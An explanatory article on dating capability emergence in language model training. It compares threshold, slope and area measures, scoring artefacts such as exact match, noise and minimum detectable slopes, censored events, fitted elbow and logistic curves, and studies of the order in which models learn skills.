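# Level and slope as measures of when a capability emerges during training

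## What it means to say when a capability emerged

To find out when a language model acquired an ability, researchers test saved copies of the model from different points in training and compare the scores. They can then date the ability in two broad ways. A level measure is based on how high the score is, for example when it first passed 50%. A slope measure is based on how fast the score is changing, often over the last part of training. The two disagree most about behaviours that never appear and behaviours that were complete before that last part began. The score is flat in both cases, so the slope is roughly zero whether the model cannot do the task at all or does it perfectly.

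Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

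During each stage of training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test it like a finished model. Some open model families, including Pythia and OLMo, come with many of their checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 Pythia checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. A step is one update of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the late ones are 10,000 steps apart. A learning curve plots the scores on one behaviour across the checkpoints of one training run.

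The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can date a capability's emergence. The same study used 21 checkpoints for the first stage of OLMo 3, with none between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000. If a score jumped between those two steps, the data would not show exactly when. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that an event is known only to have happened between two observations, before the first, or after the last.

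### Two uses of "emergence"

The word "emergent" became common in this field as a description of differences between models, not between checkpoints of one model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their curves plot performance against training compute or model size, and each point is a separate model. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply above chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

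Other researchers use "emergence" for events inside a single training run. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) treats "emergence", "breakthrough" and "phase transition" as interchangeable names for a sudden change in one model's behaviour during a brief window of training. Plots of this kind of emergence have training steps or tokens on the horizontal axis, and every point comes from the same network. In this sense of the word, a capability has an emergence point, which is when it emerges during training.

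We can say when a capability emerged even if it improved gradually. A skill that improves slowly over half the run still has a first checkpoint above 50%. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of several model families to study the order in which the tasks became feasible. They set aside how abruptly each one did.

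The two uses overlap somewhat. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints and compared their scores with pretraining loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scores began to improve markedly once the loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, reports that the relation between loss and score was often independent of model size, which would make a large model early in training comparable to a small model late in training. But the survey also describes work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with equal loss had very different capabilities, so loss cannot replace a direct test of the capability.

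### Why the date matters

Knowing when a capability emerged can help explain it. A cause has to come before its effect, so a learning curve can rule out some candidate causes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* found that certain attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, began to track grammatical structure before the model improved on a grammar test. The order alone would be weak evidence that one caused the other. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, recounts that suppressing this tracking also delayed the improvement. That makes a causal link much more plausible.

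Knowing when capabilities emerged can also help with forecasting. Liu and colleagues suggest that if skills arrive in a stable order, developers could check whether a new model is ahead of schedule or behind it. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability emerged as a result. They could use the pattern to predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Most other early-warning signs have a poorer record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have found nearly all of them by going back over saved checkpoints once they knew what the model had learned.

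The third use is deciding when to test for dangerous capabilities. If such a capability can appear within a small amount of extra training, a test that doesn't find it halfway through a run gives limited assurance about the final model. The developer needs to know both whether the model has the capability now and whether its score is rising.

### Six measures

Researchers commonly reduce a learning curve to one of six numbers.

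| Measure | How to obtain it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | First checkpoint whose score exceeds a fixed mark, the same for every model | Can it do this yet? |
| Relative threshold | First checkpoint whose score reaches a set fraction of that model's own best | When had it learned most of what it would ever learn? |
| Final level | Score at the last checkpoint | Can the finished model do this? |
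| Window slope | Slope of a line fitted over a late window, the last part of the run, chosen in advance | Is it still learning this? |
| Steepest step | Largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints, usually after smoothing | When did it learn fastest? |
| Area under the curve | Average height of the curve over training | How early and how well did it learn, taken together? |

The absolute threshold is the simplest of these, but it leaves several choices open. Liu and colleagues used thresholds of 50% and 80%, both above what guessing would achieve on their tasks. Because a noisy score can cross a threshold and fall back, one of their variants counts a task as emerged only if its score stays above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. They treated all tasks that never crossed the threshold as if they had emerged at 1,001 billion tokens, just after the 1,000-billion-token run ended. This lets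 them rank these tasks together in last place, though with more training each task might have emerged at any later point or not at all.

Threshold dating is older than the argument about emergence. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how well models predicted each of 611 words at about 200 points in training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each word. It defined a word's "age of acquisition", a term from research on young children, as the training step at which the fitted curve crossed a cutoff.

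A relative threshold depends on each model's own best score, which can make it misleading. Suppose a weak model never gets more than 10% of a task right. Half of its best score is 5%, which it may reach very early in training, so it gets an early emergence point for a task it cannot do. Liu and colleagues think this is probably why relative thresholds made their models look less alike. A model's best score is also unknown until the run ends, so a relative threshold cannot be used to monitor training.

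As already described, a window slope of zero is ambiguous. The slope also misses changes that the test does not register. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked subject–verb agreement in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's internal activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. A line fitted to the accuracy scores between those two points would be nearly flat.

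Measures of the fastest learning differ in which moment of a rise they pick out. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* uses the sharpest bend, the checkpoint where the slope afterwards most exceeds the slope before. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to the curve and takes the joint between the first two, which marks the start of the rise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit an S-shaped curve and take its centre, where it is steepest. If a rise lasts 2 billion tokens, its start and centre are about a billion tokens apart, so two papers could report different emergence points for the same data and both be right by their own definitions.

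The area under the curve is common in reinforcement learning research. *AltNet* (2025) reports it as the average reward per episode over training, a measure meant to combine speed, stability and final performance. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales it to run from 0, for an agent that never beats random play, to 1, for an agent that reaches the best performance in the study at the first checkpoint and keeps it. Because the area combines several properties, very different training histories can have the same value. For example, the area is 0.5 both for a model that scores 0.5 throughout training and for one that scores 0 for the first half and 1 for the second.

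### How scoring can create a jump

All six measures start from a score, and the scoring rule can change the shape of the curve. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit for a five-token answer only if all five tokens are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability 0.6, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.6 to the fifth power, or 0.08. At 0.7 per token the figure is 0.17, at 0.8 it is 0.33, and at 0.9 it is 0.59. Equal gains in per-token accuracy therefore produce growing gains in exact match, of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.26. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With twenty tokens, exact match is only 0.12 when per-token accuracy is 0.9 and reaches 0.82 when it is 0.99, so the curve is almost flat for most of its length and then rises steeply.

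Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, based their objection to Wei and colleagues on this arithmetic. They acknowledge that the formula is an approximation because tokens are not really independent. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make an answer correct. Under this measure, scores improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly above chance; the original tests had too few questions to show this. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

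Their argument concerned models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints, where it affects level and slope differently. A mark of 0.5 on five-token exact match corresponds to a per-token accuracy of about 0.87, so a researcher who changes the scoring rule can convert the mark and arrive at the same checkpoint. The steepest step cannot be converted this way. If per-token accuracy rises evenly through the run, no step is steeper than any other, but under exact match the last step is the steepest.

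Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Jason Wei later said that in arithmetic the right answer is really all that matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is wrong by only one token but off by 7,000. Partial credit gives a smoother curve, but that curve may measure a different and less useful skill.

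A better test is whether jumps remain under continuous scores that do track the task, and some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* rescored its checkpoints by the probability given to the correct choice and by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the turning point remained under both. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025) that found sharp transitions in how models memorise facts, even when measured by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same moment of training in several continuous measures, which would be unlikely if each break were an artefact of scoring.

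Work from the last two years has also moved the debate beyond whether jumps are real or artefacts. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that near the critical size some runs succeed and others fail, depending on their random starting point, while the probability of success rises smoothly with size. Sun and Wang (2025) saw no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of publicly ranked models, although pooling models trained so differently would blur jumps that occur at different sizes. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) describes emergence as a property of the whole network that nobody can derive from its individual neurons, and thinks the dispute over metrics misses this. Krakauer and colleagues (2025) want evidence of a new internal mechanism before they will use the word. These are reasonable demands on a theory of emergence,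 but an evaluator can determine when a capability emerged without meeting them.

Averaging can produce the opposite error by hiding jumps that did occur. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 pretraining runs. The total loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped quickly, and then levelled off. Loss is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced those drops. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested 20 checkpoints and also found that a smooth average concealed individual task types that went abruptly from failure to high accuracy. That study used exact match, so part of the abruptness may come from the scoring. It gave a separate label to task types that stayed at zero at every checkpoint, and no slope measure could have given a date for these.

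## The two measures applied to four learning curves

Four invented learning curves show where level and slope disagree. Time, t, is the percentage of training completed, and the late window is from t = 50 to t = 100.

- Curve A stays at 2%. The model never learns the behaviour.
- Curve B rises early, is steepest at t = 20 and levels off at 90%.
- Curve C rises late, is steepest at t = 75 and has the same ceiling of 90%.
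- Curve D climbs steadily from 15% to 45%, along the line 15 + 0.3t.

B and C are logistic curves, the standard S shape, with the formula

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, where the score is half of L, and k sets how sharply the curve rises. Curve B has k = 0.3 and curve C has k = 0.2.

| Measure | A (flat) | B (early) | C (late) | D (steady) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
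| Score at t = 50 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 0.6 | 30.0 |
| Final level, at t = 100 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 45.0 |
| Absolute threshold of 50% | never | 20.7 | 76.1 | never |
| Relative threshold, half of the final score | first checkpoint | 20.0 | 74.9 | 25.0 |
| Window slope, points per 1% of training | 0 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 0.30 |
| Steepest slope, points per 1% of training | 0 | 6.75 | 4.50 | 0.30 |
| Area under the curve | 2.0 | 72.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 |

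Curves A and B both have a window slope of zero, so the slope alone cannot tell them apart. The absolute threshold separates them, but it gives no emergence date for A or D, even though D would pass 50% at t = 116.7, after about a sixth more training, if it kept climbing. The final level and the window slope together distinguish all four curves.

A window slope of zero, as in A and B, is evidence against a prediction that a behaviour grows late in training. It doesn't show whether the behaviour is present, since B has a slope of zero and scores 90%. A low final level shows that the behaviour is absent, but a final level of 45% is compatible with a rising, falling or flat score.

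The relative threshold gives A the earliest date, like the weak model described earlier. It dates D only slightly later than B, although D ends at half of B's score. A relative threshold is also fragile. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defined emergence as reaching 50% of each run's maximum but dropped the rule after it failed twice, once because a single outlying score late in training had raised the maximum. For D, one spurious reading of 70% at the end would raise the threshold from 22.5% to 35% and move the emergence point from 25.0 to 66.7.

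Absolute thresholds also have a weakness, because the order in which two behaviours emerge can depend on the mark. With a mark of 30%, D emerges before C (at 50.0 and 71.5), but with a mark of 40%, C emerges before D (at 73.9 and 83.3). This happens whenever two learning curves cross, so a claim that one skill comes before another is safer if it holds at several marks.

### Formulas for the date and the slope

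To find when a logistic curve crosses a mark θ, set the score equal to θ and solve for t. Rearranging gives e^(−k(t − t₀)) = L/θ − 1, and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = t₀ − (1/k) ln(L/θ − 1)

For B with a mark of 50%, L/θ − 1 is 0.8 and its logarithm is −0.223, so B crosses the mark 0.223/0.3 ≈ 0.7 after the midpoint. If the mark is exactly half the ceiling, the logarithm is zero and the curve crosses at the midpoint. If the mark is at or above the ceiling, the formula has no solution and the curve never crosses the mark.

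The slope of a logistic curve at any moment is k × score × (1 − score/L). It reaches its maximum, Lk/4, when the score is L/2. The maximum is 90 × 0.3 / 4 = 6.75 for B and 4.50 for C. The midpoint t₀ does not appear in Lk/4, so the maximum slope does not indicate when the rise happened.

The window slope in the table is the score at the end of the window minus the score at its start, divided by the window's length. Multiplying the slope by the length gives the change in level, which for C is 1.78 × 50, or about 89 points. The subtraction removes the starting level, so if every score on D were 10 points higher, its window slope would still be 0.30, but D would now pass 50% at t = 83.3.

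Researchers more often fit a least-squares line through all the checkpoints in the window, which can give a noticeably different slope. With checkpoints at 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the fitted slope for C is 2.09. A straight line fits an S-shaped rise poorly, so this slope implies a gain of 104 points over the whole window, more than is possible on the test.

The choice of window matters at least as much. Over the last 5% of training, C has a slope of 0.20, lower than D's. An evaluator who used that shorter window would conclude that D was learning faster at the end, and would see little sign that C had gained almost 90 points in the second half of the run.

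### Changing the axes

Researchers plot training in steps, tokens or compute, often on a logarithmic axis. Changing the axis doesn't change the order in which curves from one run cross a given level, as long as the new axis increases whenever the old one does. B therefore passes 50% before C on all of these axes.

Changing the scale of the training axis can change which curve is steeper. On an ordinary axis, the slope at the midpoint is 6.75 for B and 4.50 for C. On a logarithmic axis, where slope measures the gain per proportional increase in training, C is steeper. Adding 1% to the training done so far gains B about 1.4 points at its midpoint and C about 3.4 at its own. The spacing of checkpoints can also change where a curve appears steepest. If a developer saved D at t = 10, 20, 40 and 80, the rises between neighbouring checkpoints would be 3, 6 and 12 points. The last step would look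 steepest, although D never speeds up.

The guarantee about order holds only within a single run. Suppose a small model passes the mark after 40 billion tokens and a model ten times larger passes it after 20 billion. The large model is first by tokens, but it uses roughly ten times as much computation per token, so the small model is first by compute.

Changing the score axis has a similar effect. A common choice is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the log-odds is exactly k(t − t₀), a straight line. The slope is k everywhere, so there is no steepest point left to find. A 50% mark simply becomes a log-odds of 0, and the crossing time stays where it was. (B and C have a ceiling of 0.9, so we would have to divide their scores by 0.9 first.)

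The exact-match arithmetic of the previous section is another case of rescaling. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the score on a task of r steps as q^r, where q is the probability of getting a step right given that all the earlier ones were right. This definition doesn't require the steps to be independent, but the formula still treats every step as equally hard. If q follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, q^r is steepest where q = r/(r + 1), which occurs ln(r)/k after q's own midpoint. For a ten-step task with k = 0.2, the scoring rule alone delays the steepest point by 11.5% of training.

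### Noise and the smallest detectable slope

Real scores are noisy, and a slope that looks like zero may be a small positive one. Suppose each checkpoint's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 points. The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √(sum of (tᵢ − t̄)²)

where the tᵢ are the checkpoint times and t̄ is their average. For six checkpoints from 50 to 100, the sum is 1,750 and its square root is 41.8, so the standard error is 2/41.8 = 0.048 points per 1% of training.

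The minimum detectable slope is the smallest true slope that a study would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. With the usual 5% significance test, it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 0.13, which is a gain of 6.7 points over the whole window. This calculation uses the normal distribution and treats σ as known. If the researcher has to estimate σ from the same six scores, the minimum detectable slope rises to about 0.18, or a gain of about 9 points.

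C and D are well above this limit, but a harmful behaviour that rose from 2% to 5% of responses during the window would go undetected about three times in four. Even if the estimated slope were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.7. A paper that reports "no significant slope" should therefore also report how large a slope it could have missed. A team that preregisters a slope test can work this out before training begins.

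A longer window makes the slope estimate more precise but does not lower the smallest detectable total change. With six evenly spaced checkpoints, this minimum is 6.7 points whether the window covers half the run or a fifth of it. Using more checkpoints lowers it, to 5.3 points with eleven checkpoints from 50 to 100.

An error of 2 points is within the range that published studies report. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished the run three times on different data. The final scores on individual tasks had standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Evaluation noise can be much larger. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, repeatedly evaluated fixed checkpoints and found standard deviations from 0.5 to 5.6 points. At 0.5 points, six checkpoints would be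 enough to detect a gain of 1.7 points over the window. At 5.6 points, the smallest detectable gain is almost 19 points, and a study would miss D's gain of 15 points about four times in ten.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the scatter of the last few checkpoints when a model is too expensive to train repeatedly. This works well once the score has levelled off, but while the score is still rising, the trend adds to the scatter. The six late-window scores of D have a standard deviation of 5.6 points even though the curve has no noise. For a study of slopes, the scatter around the fitted line is a better measure of the noise.

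Noise affects thresholds too, and usually makes emergence look earlier than it was. A score that truly stays at 47%, with an error of 2 points, has a 7% chance of reading above 50% at any one checkpoint, but an even chance of doing so at least once over ten checkpoints. A rule like Liu and colleagues' three checkpoints in a row guards against this. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) counts a crossing only if the next three evaluations also stay at or above the threshold, which makes a false crossing in this example very unlikely. However, this rule misses a real crossing at any of the last three checkpoints.

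Such rules also need to state which checkpoint gives the date. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) requires six successive evaluations at 95% or above, 100 training steps apart, and reports the last of the six. Reporting the first would give a date 500 steps earlier.

### Events that happen between checkpoints or after the end

Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, has standard methods for censored events. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) calls an event right-censored if it happens after the last observation, left-censored if it happens before the first, and interval-censored if it happens between two observations.

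To estimate typical emergence times from many runs, we assume a family of distributions and choose the member that makes the observations most probable. That probability is called the likelihood. Let F(t) be the probability that a capability has emerged by time t, and let f(t) be its density. Each run contributes one factor to the likelihood, and *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the factor for each case.

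| What we know about the run | Factor in the likelihood | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time t | f(t) | A continuous record of C crossing 50% |
| Later than c (right-censored) | 1 − F(c) | A and D with a mark of 50%: 1 − F(100) |
| Earlier than c (left-censored) | F(c) | D with a mark of 10% and a first checkpoint at t = 10: F(10) |
| Between a and b (interval-censored) | F(b) − F(a) | C with a mark of 50% and checkpoints every 10%: F(80) − F(70) |

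Many papers simplify the interval case by taking the midpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) places the emergence point halfway between the first checkpoint with a correct answer and the one before it. With checkpoints every 10%, this would give 75 for C (true crossing 76.1) and 25 for B (true crossing 20.7). The error is at most half the checkpoint spacing, which is harmless if the events being compared are far apart.

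Right-censoring causes larger errors, as real training runs show. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks often show grokking, meaning that they fit their training examples early but begin to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. The researchers tested each network every 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), took the first score above 95% as the emergence point, and stopped at 50,000 epochs.

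Of 25 one-layer networks with a standard design, only 8 crossed the mark. Their average crossing time was 37,350 epochs, but that leaves out the 17 slowest runs. Counting each of those as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, which is still too low because none of the 17 had crossed by then. If a run that has not yet crossed had the same chance of crossing in every epoch, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the average would be 143,600 epochs, which is the total number of epochs observed before crossing or stopping (1,148,800) divided by the 8 crossings. But a constant chance is implausible for grokking, where crossings cluster late in the run, so this estimate is no better established than the other two, and the runs provide little evidence about what would have happened after epoch 50,000.

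The standard method also assumes that when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. Fixing the training budget in advance meets this condition, but stopping a run early because the score looks flat violates it and tends to cut off the runs in which the capability would have emerged late.

Some runs might never cross the threshold, however long they lasted. Chen describes mixture cure models for this situation, in which a fraction ω of cases will never have the event. The probability of still waiting at time t is then ω + (1 − ω)S₀(t), where S₀(t) is the same probability among the other cases. Estimating ω is hard because a run that would never cross looks the same in the data as one that would have crossed after observation ended. With a 50% threshold, A and D are both recorded as "later than 100", but the slope distinguishes them because D is rising and A is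 not.

That evidence is suggestive at best, because a capability can also arrive abruptly after a long flat stretch. Howe separates runs that needed more training from runs that had learned the wrong internal structure and were stuck. For a firmer comparison, he also trained networks that could not learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Some saw no repetition in training, and others had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism.

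### Behaviours that rise and then fade

All four curves stay level or go up. A fifth curve, E, rises to 80% at t = 75 and then falls back symmetrically, following 80 × e^(−(t − 75)²/200). Its late-window checkpoints are 3.5, 26.0, 70.6, 70.6, 26.0 and 3.5. The window slope is zero, whether we compare the two ends or fit a line, and the final level is 3.5%, so E looks like A by both measures. Only the first crossing of 50%, at t = 65.3, shows that the model could do the task at some point, but not that E fell back below 50% at t = 84.7.

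A zero slope therefore rules out late growth only if the scores also lie close to the fitted line. In this example, the scores are up to 37 points from the line, which readers can see on a plot but not in a table of slopes.

Curves like E do occur. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that a 65-billion-parameter open model answered some questions correctly in the middle of training but not at the final checkpoints, while its overall score kept improving. Howe found a partial loss in the smallest Pythia model he tested. A score for its induction mechanism reached 0.93 early in training and had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

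Such losses can change which of two designs looks better. Hampton and colleagues also trained 50 two-layer networks, 25 with the standard design and 25 with a modified one that, among other changes, keeps the network's internal vectors at a fixed length. All 50 crossed the 95% mark. The modified networks took 1,608 epochs on average and the standard ones 18,368, and fewer of the modified networks ever dropped back below the mark (7 against 22). At epoch 50,000, however, 23 of the standard networks were above the mark and only 20 of the modified ones. The modified design is therefore far ahead on first crossing but slightly behind on final level, though a difference of three runs is small enough to be chance. The researchers decided to look at relapses only after seeing the results, and they recommend that future studies preregister both outcomes.

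A capability can also be lost briefly between checkpoints. The *Post-Grokking Collapse* experiments followed networks whose accuracy dropped suddenly after thousands of steps at near-perfect levels. In one of five runs, a log recorded every 100 steps missed the first short failures. The researchers found them by rerunning that part of training and measuring accuracy on the training examples after every step.

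### Fitted curves that give both quantities

Fitting a suitable curve to all the checkpoints gives a researcher both a date and a slope. The three-segment fits described earlier do this, and two papers from 2024 show what else such a fit can and cannot provide.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a flat line that bends upwards at one point. Machine learning researchers know this shape as a ReLU. The horizontal axis is pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves:

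score = floor + slope × max(elbow − loss, 0)

The score stays at the floor while the loss is above the elbow, then rises in a straight line as the loss falls below it. The elbow is the emergence point, and the slope is a separate parameter of the same fit.

The forecasts mentioned earlier were predictions of this elbow, made from models that still scored at chance. Fine-tuning on more data moved the elbow towards weaker models. Snell and colleagues fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated back to almost no fine-tuning. Using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the elbow to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) on all four of their benchmarks. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

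The researchers did not use the slope to judge those predictions, and they acknowledge that comparing only dates could miss a difference between two training datasets. The dataset with the earlier elbow looks better, but its scores could in principle rise more slowly afterward. This did not happen on the two benchmarks where they checked.

An elbow also marks the start of a rise, when the level is still near zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were past the elbow but scored below 3%, while always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%. Nobody could have known from those checkpoints alone that the rise had begun. They were also far below a 50% threshold for emergence.

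Fitting an elbow requires at least three checkpoints on the right part of the curve, and their spacing matters. The GSM8K prediction missed by 0.16 nats when the fit used only the last three checkpoints. When it used every other checkpoint from the last six, the prediction missed by 0.02 or 0.04 nats, depending on which three. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning on all the data moved the elbow to before the earliest checkpoint (left-censoring), so the researchers could locate an elbow only by fine-tuning on less data.

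Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived logistic curves from theory in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. In their model, a skill's strength is the product of two parameters, and training adjusts both. Growth in either speeds up growth in the other, so a skill that starts near zero rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its target. The solution is exactly the logistic curve used for B and C, with a ceiling of 1. The rate k is proportional to how often the skill occurs in the training data.

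The paper defines a skill's emergent time as the time when its strength first reaches a small fraction ε of its target, such as 5%. This is the crossing time derived above with L = 1 and θ = ε. The paper defines the saturation time as how long the skill then takes to reach 1 − ε, which equals (2/k) ln(1/ε − 1). Since k also determines the steepest slope, the saturation time is a slope measure expressed as a duration. When each curve is measured against its own ceiling, B has an emergent time of 10.2 and a saturation time of 19.6, and C has an emergent time of 60.3 and a saturation time of 29.4.

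In this model, level and slope always give the same order of skills. If all skills start at the same strength, one that is half as common takes twice as long to emerge and to saturate. B and C do not fit that pattern. A skill with B's starting strength and C's rate of 0.2 would reach its midpoint at t = 30, but C reaches its midpoint at t = 75. A late, fairly steep rise like C's therefore needs another explanation, such as dependence on a skill that has to develop first.

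Nam and colleagues tested the theory on a small two-layer network learning five artificial skills, each of which required telling whether a few specific bits contained an odd or even number of ones. After they adjusted one constant to fit a single skill, the theory predicted when the others would emerge, but it was less accurate about how long the network took to finish learning them. The network used several neurons for each skill, and some learned much more slowly than others, so its learning curves had a longer tail than a single logistic curve.

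## The order in which language models learn skills, measured three ways

Level and slope often put skills in different orders in real language models, although they always give the same order in the theory of Nam and colleagues. Liu and colleagues proposed the "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that, during pretraining, skills emerge in much the same order in every model, and a skill built from simpler ones emerges after them. The order was closely matched across their models under absolute thresholds but much less closely under relative ones. A September 2026 reanalysis of some learning curves from the same project, using slope and area measures, found that the apparent role of the simpler skills also depended on the measure.

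### The tasks and the models

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple ones, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple operations. In one, the model has to give the gerund in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Because the researchers built the composites, they know which simple tasks each one contains. They don't claim that a model's internal computation divides the same way.

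All the tasks use exact-match scoring, and some have very few questions. Basic arithmetic has 10, three of the logic tasks have 12, and many others have 20. On a 20-question task, a model needs 17 correct answers to exceed 80%. If its true accuracy is 70%, it has an 11% chance of reaching 17 at any one checkpoint, so some emergence points will be too early by chance.

The paper's text describes nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3, three sizes of Pythia, and two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language, while Crystal's training data leaned towards code. Nine models form 36 pairs, but the main table of correlations has ten models and 45 pairs because it also includes Pythia-2.8B, which is missing from the description of the methods. Excluding Pythia-2.8B would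 only raise the mean correlation from 0.81 to 0.82.

Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion tokens. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are on average 50 billion apart. The Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens, so their checkpoints would be about 15 billion apart. Two tasks that emerge between the same two checkpoints are tied in the order of emergence.

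### Agreement under absolute thresholds

To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence point in each model and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. The value of ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

With a threshold of 80%, the mean over the 45 pairs was 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, was for OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M, which differ in size by a factor of about 30. The highest, 0.93, was for all three pairings of the larger OLMo models. Amber and Crystal reached 0.87 despite their different training data. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early in every model. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally many harder tasks and composites.

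The paper's appendix repeats the comparison for nine models with other definitions of emergence. Mean agreement between pairs of models was 0.86 with a threshold of 50%, and 0.79 with a threshold of 80% that the score had to exceed for three checkpoints in a row. Agreement was high under both definitions, but it changed considerably for some pairs. It fell from 0.89 at 50% to 0.72 at 80% for OLMo-2 1B and 7B, and rose from 0.87 to 0.93 for OLMo-2 7B and 13B.

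### One last place for tasks that never emerged

Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that never crossed the threshold in last place, at 1,001 billion tokens. Tied values usually each receive the average of the positions they occupy, as *Evaluation of Gene Association Methods for Coexpression Network Construction* explains. Researchers in other fields treat censored data, which are measurements outside the range a test can register, in the same way. *Censored data considerations and analytical approaches for salivary bioscience data* recommends rank correlations for such data, partly because all the censored values then receive the same rank.

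A shared last place can raise the correlation considerably. Suppose two models are tested on ten tasks, neither ever learns six of them, and they learn the other four in opposite orders, 1-2-3-4 and 4-3-2-1. The six unlearned tasks occupy positions 5 to 10, so each gets rank 7.5 in both models. The correlation is −1 over the four learned tasks but 0.85 over all ten.

This is not a mistake in the arithmetic, since the two models really do agree about which tasks are too hard. But ρ then combines two kinds of agreement, about whether a skill emerges and about when. If a fraction p of the tasks never emerges in either model, and the rest emerge in random order, the expected correlation for a large set of tasks is about

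ρ ≈ 3p / (1 + p + p²)

For p = 1/5 this is 0.48, and for p = 1/3 it is 0.69.

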